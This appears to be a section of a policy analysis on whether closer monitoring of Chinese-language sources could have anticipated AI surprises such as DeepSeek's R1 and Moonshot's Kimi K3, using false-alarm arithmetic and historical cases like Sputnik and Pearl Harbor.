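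Good analysis can still go unheeded. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, recalls that Congress's own investigators warned about equipment from Huawei and ZTE in 2012. The warning was early, public and in English, but small American carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it.

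### Reporters who cannot get in

Viola Zhou covers China's technology industry for the news site Rest of World. In a March 2025 interview with Columbia Journalism Review, she said that foreign outlets find it very hard to get journalist visas for China, and that Chinese citizens are not usually allowed to work there as foreign correspondents. Most reporters who cover the subject, including Zhou, therefore work from abroad, by phone and by following people online.

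Chinese founders also avoid English-language media. According to Zhou, attention is bad for a Chinese technology entrepreneur, and English-language coverage is especially risky because any remark may be used in a story about rivalry with America. Chinese outlets are safer, since most mainstream ones are state-run and will not make a founder sound critical of the authorities. This may help explain why Liang Wenfeng gave his two known interviews to a Chinese publication. The most accessible Chinese articles about a company may therefore be the most flattering.

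A reporter who is fluent in Chinese can still be refused a visa or an interview with a founder. But these limits may make fluency more important, because a reporter who can't visit a company depends heavily on what its staff write online and say on the phone.

Zhou's experience also shows that knowing Chinese is not enough to follow Chinese AI. After R1 came out, she found DeepSeek's researchers on X discussing technical problems with people at American companies, but she could not understand the problems. Although she follows Chinese technology for a living, she said that before DeepSeek she too had held the stereotype that China's best researchers tend to end up in the United States.

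### What laboratories, customers and investors do

American laboratories probably follow their Chinese rivals more closely than anyone else in the West does, although they publish little about how. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote about DeepSeek's V2 within weeks of its release, and the exchanges Zhou saw suggest that researchers in the two countries talk directly. Laboratories also test Chinese models. According to the House committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older.

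If that is right, the lag in this skill was already slightly shorter than the six to 12 months Dario Amodei had guessed in May. The developer may have stood to gain from alarming Congress about a free competitor. But NIST had separately called Zhipu's model the best open-weight model yet at hacking, which makes the claim more believable.

None of this requires much Chinese, so OpenAI's failure to expect a Chinese follower before R1 looks like a problem of attention or assumptions. The government also needs to learn what laboratories know. The Senate committee says it has repeatedly heard of a gap in how the government deals with AI companies over foreign spying and misuse. Its 2027 bill would set up a three-year pilot at the National Security Agency to share threat information with leading developers.

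Officials' interest in laboratories is largely about theft. Five days after K3's launch, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The threat may be serious, but an agency that looks mainly for theft will learn little about methods that Chinese engineers invent themselves, such as DeepSeek's way of compressing memory.

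Companies that use Chinese models can also compare them with others on their own work, which may teach them more than a public benchmark would, but they have little reason to publish the results. The House committee questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer about their use of Chinese models and reviewed internal evaluation records. It found much of this use hard to track.

Much less is documented about how investors follow Chinese AI. The Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who reported a 3% gap in October 2026 used a public English leaderboard, which can rank a model only after its release. Investors can also buy research from companies that find and translate Chinese sources. Strider, one such firm, worked with SCSP on a June 2025 report that gave the addresses, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centers. The Washington Times noted that the report was explicitly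 aimed at private companies as well as the government. There is no public evidence on how many investors use such research or whether it improves their forecasts.

### What machine translation changes

Anyone with a link to a Chinese article can now read a decent translation in seconds. This greatly weakens language as an explanation for why people don't read Chinese texts they already know about. A portfolio manager who ignores an interview with a Chinese founder can no longer reasonably blame the time or expense of translating it.

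Choosing what to translate is harder. Merchant reported that in 2017 the US agency that analyzes satellite images held a contest to find Chinese missile sites. A computer and a human team each found 90% of the sites, but the computer took 42 minutes and the people about 56 hours. The computer's programmers knew what a missile site looks like, but nobody has an equally clear picture of a start-up that is about to surprise the world, so a program that searches Chinese news for one will raise many false alarms.

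Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a system translates 10,000 Chinese documents a week and ten of them matter. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 2% of the rest:

9 useful + 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 9 + 200 = 209 flagged documents

Only about 4% of the flagged documents are useful. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to judge each one, judging them all takes 52 hours, more than a normal working week. Translation has become almost free, but the analyst still doesn't have enough time to judge every document.

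A well-translated source can also mislead. Since 2023, companies have had to file generative AI models with Chinese regulators before offering them to the public. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's article for ChinaTalk, analyzes more than 6,000 of these records. The register shows in detail who is building AI in China, but it lists families of models, so V3 and R1 share a single "DeepSeek" entry. Someone who read the whole register in January 2025 could not have learned from it how capable R1 was.

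The number of entries is also hard to interpret, because many local governments pay companies to register models. One Shanghai district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. A rise in registrations could therefore reflect larger subsidies as much as better AI. Analysts need to know about these rewards as well as have an accurate translation of the figures.

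Translation tools make mistakes. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the 2024 intelligence strategy warned of "inaccuracies and hallucinations" in generative AI. The December 2025 law required the agencies to set standards for testing AI models on tasks including machine translation. Small errors matter more in this field than in most because a mistranslated technical term can make a minor improvement look like a breakthrough.

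The language explanation holds up only if it means that Western observers don't know the Chinese industry well enough. Experienced readers know which outlets have good sources inside companies, which announcements are mainly for local officials, and when a founder is saying something unusual. These readers usually know Chinese, but more translators or machine translation would not supply the same judgment.

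## What better monitoring could have changed

Monitoring is worth paying for if it changes what somebody does. The two surprises exposed four judgments that better information might have corrected.

| Judgment | What would have corrected it | Language of the evidence | Who had to act | Realistic warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap training will cut demand for chips (investors, January 2025) | What the V3 cost figure left out, and how fast training normally gets cheaper | English | Analysts and fund managers | One month |
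| The first follower will be American (OpenAI, 2024) | Test scores of the R1-Lite preview | English and Chinese | OpenAI and the officials it had briefed | Two months |
| Export controls are already holding China back (officials, to January 2025) | What Chinese companies could legally buy before October 2023 | Mostly English | Commerce Department and White House | 15 months |
| China is six to 12 months behind (mid-2026) | The measured lag of Kimi K2.6, then reports about K3 | English | Officials, laboratories and investors | Up to three months; a few days for K3 itself |

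### Four corrections and when they were possible

Besides noticing what DeepSeek's cost figure left out, investors in January 2025 needed to know how fast training gets cheaper anyway. In a note to his testimony, Fist estimated that V3 cost about a tenth as much as an equally good American model from eight months earlier. He also noted that the cost of a given level of performance normally falls about fourfold each year. Over eight months, the normal saving is:

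4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5 times

The remaining factor of four (10 ÷ 2.5) is about one more year of the trend. If the outside estimates of the American model's cost are right, DeepSeek was therefore about a year ahead of the trend. That deserved some reaction, but investors who knew only the $5.6 million figure had no trend to compare it with.

Even an investor who understood DeepSeek perfectly in December had good reason to keep Nvidia shares, because demand for computing power went on to rise, driven partly by DeepSeek's own models, as The Decoder notes. That investor would have lost 17% on 27 January along with other shareholders. Understanding DeepSeek was a reason to buy that afternoon, but predicting the panic took a different skill.

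OpenAI briefed officials before it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. DeepSeek didn't show its R1-Lite preview until November, so the briefing could not have included the preview's scores, but OpenAI could have sent a correction two months before R1's release. The AI policy researchers Heim and Huang pointed out just after that release that the scores had been public since November. It's harder to say what a correction would have achieved. Two months is too short to rewrite chip rules or build a data center, but officials could at least have had someone test the preview, so that senators would have an answer when they asked whether DeepSeek was as good as it claimed.

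Officials had much longer to correct their expectations of export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the October 2022 rules. Heim and Huang judged these chips to be about as good as the H100 for DeepSeek's work, and dated the first real restrictions to October 2023, when the government banned the H800 too. Whoever drafted that second rule must have known that Chinese companies had been buying chips nearly as good as the forbidden ones. In the 15 months before R1, officials could have concluded that Chinese laboratories would go on training with those chips for years. Chinese reports about High-Flyer's cluster would have pointed them to a specific company, but they could have reached this conclusion without those reports.

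Heim and Huang also explain why controls act slowly. In January 2025 Chinese companies were still running data centers they had filled with tens of thousands of chips before the restrictions, while American companies were building centers for hundreds of thousands. The difference should hurt Chinese companies most when they need to expand or replace their centers. An official who expected visible damage by January 2025 expected it too soon, and R1 could not show whether the controls would eventually work.

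The estimated lead of six to 12 months needed the smallest correction. Dario Amodei applied it only to hacking, where it still held after K3 in July. As an estimate of general ability, it was a little long. Ryan Fedasiuk put the conventional wisdom at six to eight months and wrote that K3 had overturned it, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *On Kimi K3*, by the commentator thezvi, put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, which is still within that range. Kimi K2.6 had trailed by five months on Epoch AI's index in April, so a careful reader could have shortened the estimate somewhat before K3 came out.

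### How often an alarm would be right

All four corrections look easy because we know which laboratory or model mattered. A monitor working in advance has to watch many laboratories that will achieve little, and every alarm costs somebody time or money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government office follows 100 laboratories for a year and that five of them will produce a startling model. The office raises an alarm about four of those five. It also raises one about 20% of the other 95, which makes 19 false alarms:

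4 ÷ (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

Only about one alarm in six is right, although the office catches 80% of the breakthroughs and correctly ignores 80% of the rest. Acting on an alarm pays when:

chance that the alarm is right × benefit of acting on a true alarm > cost of acting

With these numbers, the benefit has to be at least 5.75 times the cost (23 ÷ 4). Cheap responses can easily meet that threshold. If each alarm leads to a $50,000 technical review, the reviews pay for themselves as long as understanding a real breakthrough early is worth more than $287,500.

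Expensive responses are another matter. Imagine a fund that owns $100 million of chip shares and sells them for a month at every alarm, at a cost of $1 million in fees and missed gains. The sale avoids a $17 million loss only if the laboratory succeeds and the market then panics as it did over R1. If one breakthrough in four causes such a panic, the expected saving per alarm is:

0.174 × 0.25 × $17 million ≈ $0.74 million

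The fund loses about $260,000 on average each time it acts.

An analyst who knows the Chinese industry could change this result by removing false alarms, for example by recognizing which announcements companies write mainly for local officials. If the 19 false alarms fell to nine, 31% of the alarms would be right (4 ÷ 13). The office would save ten reviews, or $500,000 a year, and the fund would gain about $310,000 per alarm instead of losing money. Nobody seems to have measured whether such an analyst halves the number of false alarms, and anyone who wants to hire more of them should try to find out.

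Being right most of the time is not enough to make a forecaster useful. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he was "only wrong twice". He was right about 96% of the time, but he failed to predict either world war.

The harm done by each kind of error matters as much as its frequency. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, model an analyst who must either alert a decision-maker now or wait for more evidence. They apply the model to Pearl Harbor and conclude that the probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but that the consequences were severe enough to make the analysis valuable. Waiting usually does much less harm in AI than it did in 1941, because testers can examine a downloadable model within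 days and its release is not itself an attack. That is a reason to reserve alarms for cases in which somebody can use the extra weeks of warning.

### Why leaders miss warnings that reach them

False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Betts notes that Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had wrongly expected an attack in May and could no longer persuade his colleagues when he correctly expected one in October. Wu Dao 2.0, the overpraised Chinese model of 2021, may have made some Western analysts slower to believe favorable reports about DeepSeek.

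Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the classic account of a missed warning. American codebreakers could read top-secret Japanese messages before the attack, and Washington predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter called a clue that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory material around it noise. Signals are hard to tell from noise until the event shows us which danger to look for. High-Flyer's claim to have 10,000 chips looks like an obvious signal now, but in 2023 it was one among the claims of dozens of developers.

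More translation brings in noise as well as signals, so it helps only if someone can sort them. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations", meaning that people prepare for familiar dangers instead of likely ones. OpenAI's failure to expect a Chinese follower fits that description quite well.

Betts is more pessimistic than Wohlstetter about reform. He argues that no reorganization can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence stays ambiguous and the reforms themselves decay. In his view, most major failures come from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than from analysts who overlook data. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to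 finished analysis. In October 1973, analysts made the opposite mistake and disregarded warning signs that contradicted their finished assessments. Sending officials large amounts of translated Chinese news every day might make warning signs harder to miss, but it might also draw attention away from finished analysis. Officials also have limited time to read. Betts recalls that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work.

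Betts's pessimism applies only partly to AI. He was writing largely about wars, in which the enemy hides its preparations and the victim may get only one chance to be right. Chinese laboratories publish much of what they do, and their frequent releases let forecasters check their predictions quickly. Reform has also worked in one respect, since governments now test new models much faster than they did in 2025. His point about leaders is harder to dismiss, and the launch of Sputnik illustrates it better than any recent case.

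### What Moscow announced before Sputnik

Many commentators called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Fist objects that Sputnik was a dramatic leap built on Soviet technology, while DeepSeek trailed American models and depended on American chips and ideas. He is right about the technology, but Sputnik is still a useful test of the claim about monitoring because historians can now compare what the Soviet Union published with what the US government knew.

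The Soviet side of the table below comes mainly from Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, and the American side from Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's own journal.

| Date | Who | Statement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 1955 | Moscow evening newspaper | A new commission will work toward an automatic laboratory in space |
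| 2 August 1955 | Leonid Sedov, its chairman, to about 50 journalists | A satellite will be possible within two years |
| December 1955 | US intelligence | The Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958 |
| March 1957 | US intelligence | They could do it in 1957 |
| During 1957 | The Soviet journal *Radio* | The frequencies on which amateurs can track the satellite |
| Summer 1957 | A scientist, to the Soviet press | The launch will come in the next few months |
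| 5 July 1957 | CIA director | Too little evidence to give a probability for any date |
| 27 August 1957 | TASS, the Soviet news agency | An intercontinental missile has flown successfully |
| 30 September 1957 | A Soviet scientist in Washington | The satellite is still undergoing tests |

The language barrier hardly slowed the Americans. The CIA circulated an item on the new commission five days after the Moscow newspaper announced it. At RAND, an American research institute, Firmin Krieger (1957) surveyed Soviet writing on spaceflight in *Behind the Sputniks*, which the Wilson Center's *New Sources on Sputnik* recommends as an excellent collection of translations. The survey runs up to the launch, so it came too late to warn the public, but it shows how much the Soviet media had printed during the 1950s.

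The warning also reached the president. The CIA briefed Dwight Eisenhower and the National Security Council several times. In 1954, a CIA official had urged that the United States launch first for the sake of prestige, and in 1955 Eisenhower approved a policy paper that acknowledged the prestige at stake. His administration then chose a Navy rocket that would not be ready before 1958 over an Army one that could have flown a year earlier. He wanted a scientific satellite, separate from the military missile programs, and a precedent for flying over other countries. Better monitoring would not have changed that choice, because he already had the information and cared more about those goals.

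Sputnik shocked the public because American newspapers had mostly ignored or dismissed the missile announcement of 27 August, and because the government kept secret much of what made Eisenhower calm. Those secrets included photographs from U-2 spy planes, which suggested that Soviet missiles were not far ahead. The CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress, and an Ohio congressman who was probably not among them accused it of being "asleep at the switch".

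We should read the CIA's account of its own success with some suspicion. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that agencies sometimes produce such records to cover themselves. The estimates date from before the launch, so hindsight did not improve them, but they were far from perfect. CIA analysts expected the launch from the wrong test site. In January 1956 they thought it could come as early as that year, although the Soviet government formally approved a satellite only that month.

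Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which is knowing that something is likely within a certain period, from tactical warning, which gives the date. The CIA had good strategic warning of Sputnik but almost no tactical warning. Its senior scientist Herbert Scoville later described it as a case "where we guessed right, but still did not succeed", because the analysts had too few hard facts to make anyone act. OpenAI's estimate of four to six months was also good strategic warning, and it seems to have had similarly little effect.

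### Where more Chinese-language work would help

The best argument for reading more Chinese sources is that they could have helped explain a surprise in the days after it. On Sunday 26 January 2025, the day before the sell-off, the Chinese investment firm Shixiang gathered dozens of researchers, investors and other specialists for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. ChinaTalk published a translation of the main points two days later in *DeepSeek: The View from China*. The participants thought that demand for computing power remained strong and that Nvidia would keep growing as long as AI did. They attributed DeepSeek's low costs partly to its being a follower, which they thought needs about a tenth of the leader's computing power because it can skip the failed experiments. They put China's lag at three to nine months, whereas outsiders had believed it was two years. Their estimate is consistent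 with Epoch AI's average of seven months.

The Chinese summary seems to have appeared on the Sunday. If so, a fund manager who could read it had a good argument against selling on Monday morning, one of the few points in this episode where knowing Chinese could have saved someone a lot of money. But the participants also expected short-term pressure on share prices, so a nervous reader could have taken the summary as a reason to sell.

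Heim and Huang published their analysis at about the same time and reached a similar conclusion about computing power. They argued that cheaper training lets smaller companies reach a given level of ability, and lets companies with huge clusters use the savings to build something stronger. The second effect makes chips more valuable, which is nearly the opposite of what the sellers assumed. They also said the government should look again at Nvidia's H20, a chip that companies could still sell to China and that was very good at running finished models.

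Both pieces show the limits of fast work. Heim and Huang, like Mok, misread the fourfold efficiency gap Liang Wenfeng described as a shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk dated Liang's second interview to November 2024, when its own translation came out, but the original had appeared four months earlier. It also used machine translation for 31 numbered points of technical discussion. ChinaTalk had many people who read Chinese, but it was short of time or technical expertise that week.

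Chinese sources can also help establish how many chips a company owns. Heim and Huang repeated a report that DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s. The participants in Shixiang's meeting flatly rejected a similar figure and put the stock at 10,000 old A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. A large stock would suggest that chips had got past the controls or that the controls had come too late, while a small one would suggest that DeepSeek had learned to manage with fewer chips. The participants had reason to present DeepSeek as law-abiding, so their figure doesn't settle the matter. Purchase records and data-center permits, many of which would be in Chinese, might settle it.

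Chinese sources will also matter more if more laboratories stop releasing their models, because outsiders will no longer be able to download and test them freely and will have to rely more on interviews, job advertisements and official filings. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, observed that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, although Moonshot published K3's weights two months later.

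Policy debates also need people who read Chinese to check quotations. In one paper, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet as evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Elsewhere in the paper, it discounts claims by Chinese officials and state media that export controls are futile, on the grounds that they are probably trying to influence American policy. Both judgments may be correct, but most American readers can't check the originals and decide for themselves.

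### What nobody could have read

Some of the information that people wanted did not exist yet. The first three flights of the rocket that carried Sputnik all failed, between May and July 1957. It first succeeded on 21 August, so even its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, knew that it worked only 44 days before Sputnik's launch. He then moved the launch forward by two days because he suspected the Americans of planning one of their own. Local KGB officers had correctly assured him that they were not, but he didn't believe them. Korolev signed the order for the 4 October launch on 2 October, so no translator could have learned the date much before then.

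AI developers face a similar uncertainty. They know how much computing a training run will use, but they find out how good the model is only as they train and test it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese laboratories take about as long, even a perfect leak from inside one would give about six weeks' notice of a finished model. Any earlier warning would be a forecast and would have to allow for training runs with disappointing results.

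Following Chinese opinion would not have given much more warning. ChinaTalk wrote, probably with some exaggeration, that China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024.

Slower indicators give earlier warning but support less specific forecasts. JPMorgan Chase recommends watching indicators such as China's electricity grid and the pace of American permits for new power supplies, which it expects to shape the competition years before their effects appear in benchmarks. Such indicators could have supported a forecast that China would stay close, but not a forecast of R1's release in January 2025.

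### Decisions that depend on six months

Suppose that better monitoring moved the estimate of China's lag from 12 months to six. Its worth would depend on who was using it:

value of the better estimate = chance that it changes the choice × gain from the better choice

Knowing how far Chinese models lag American ones could matter a great deal to a company trying to repair its software before a Chinese model can find the flaws. If the repairs take nine months, the company finishes three months early with a 12-month lag but stays exposed for three months with a six-month lag. A company that expected the shorter lag could hire more engineers at the start. Six months was the better guess if the American developer that reported to Congress in September was right that Zhipu's model had matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after five months.

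Decisions about safety also depend on the size of the lead. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without enough precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A three-month delay for safety testing uses up a quarter of a 12-month lead but half of a six-month one. A government that would accept that delay only with the longer lead needs to know which lead it has.

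A lead measured in months also understates what is at stake when progress is fast. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind handles tasks about a third as long as the leader's (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8), and a model 12 months behind handles tasks an eighth as long. This gap matters little to a business with routine work. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models to handle 95% of companies' queries eventually. A company can also find out whether a cheap model is good enough by trying it.

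The case for export controls depends much less on the size of the US lead than the public argument implies. Anthropic's *2028* describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States tightens its controls, stops distillation and leads by 12 to 24 months in 2028. In the second, it fails to act and leads by only a few months. Anthropic put the lead in May 2026 at "at least several months". Its recommendations would be the same whether the lead were four months or ten, because a short lead makes action urgent and a long one is worth protecting. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these recommendations, because it sells the models that its competitors distill.

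The lag can't settle the dispute over controls either, because both sides can explain a lag of any length. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes how close China is partly to smuggled chips, overseas data centers and distillation. This argument lets supporters credit the controls for a long lag and blame loopholes for a short one. Opponents can say that a short lag shows the controls have failed, and that America doesn't need them if the lag is long. Some official advice doesn't depend on the estimate. A congressional commission on China made a crash program to build AGI its top recommendation in 2024, The Washington Times reported, when many people still thought China was two years behind.

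A better estimate of China's chip production would be more useful for this decision. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If the true figure were 20% and rising, China could soon replace much of what the controls withhold, and the case for them would be weaker. Finding the true figure would take people who understand chip factories and can read Chinese. The company with nine months of repairs doesn't need that expertise, because UK AISI and CAISI publish their hacking tests in English.
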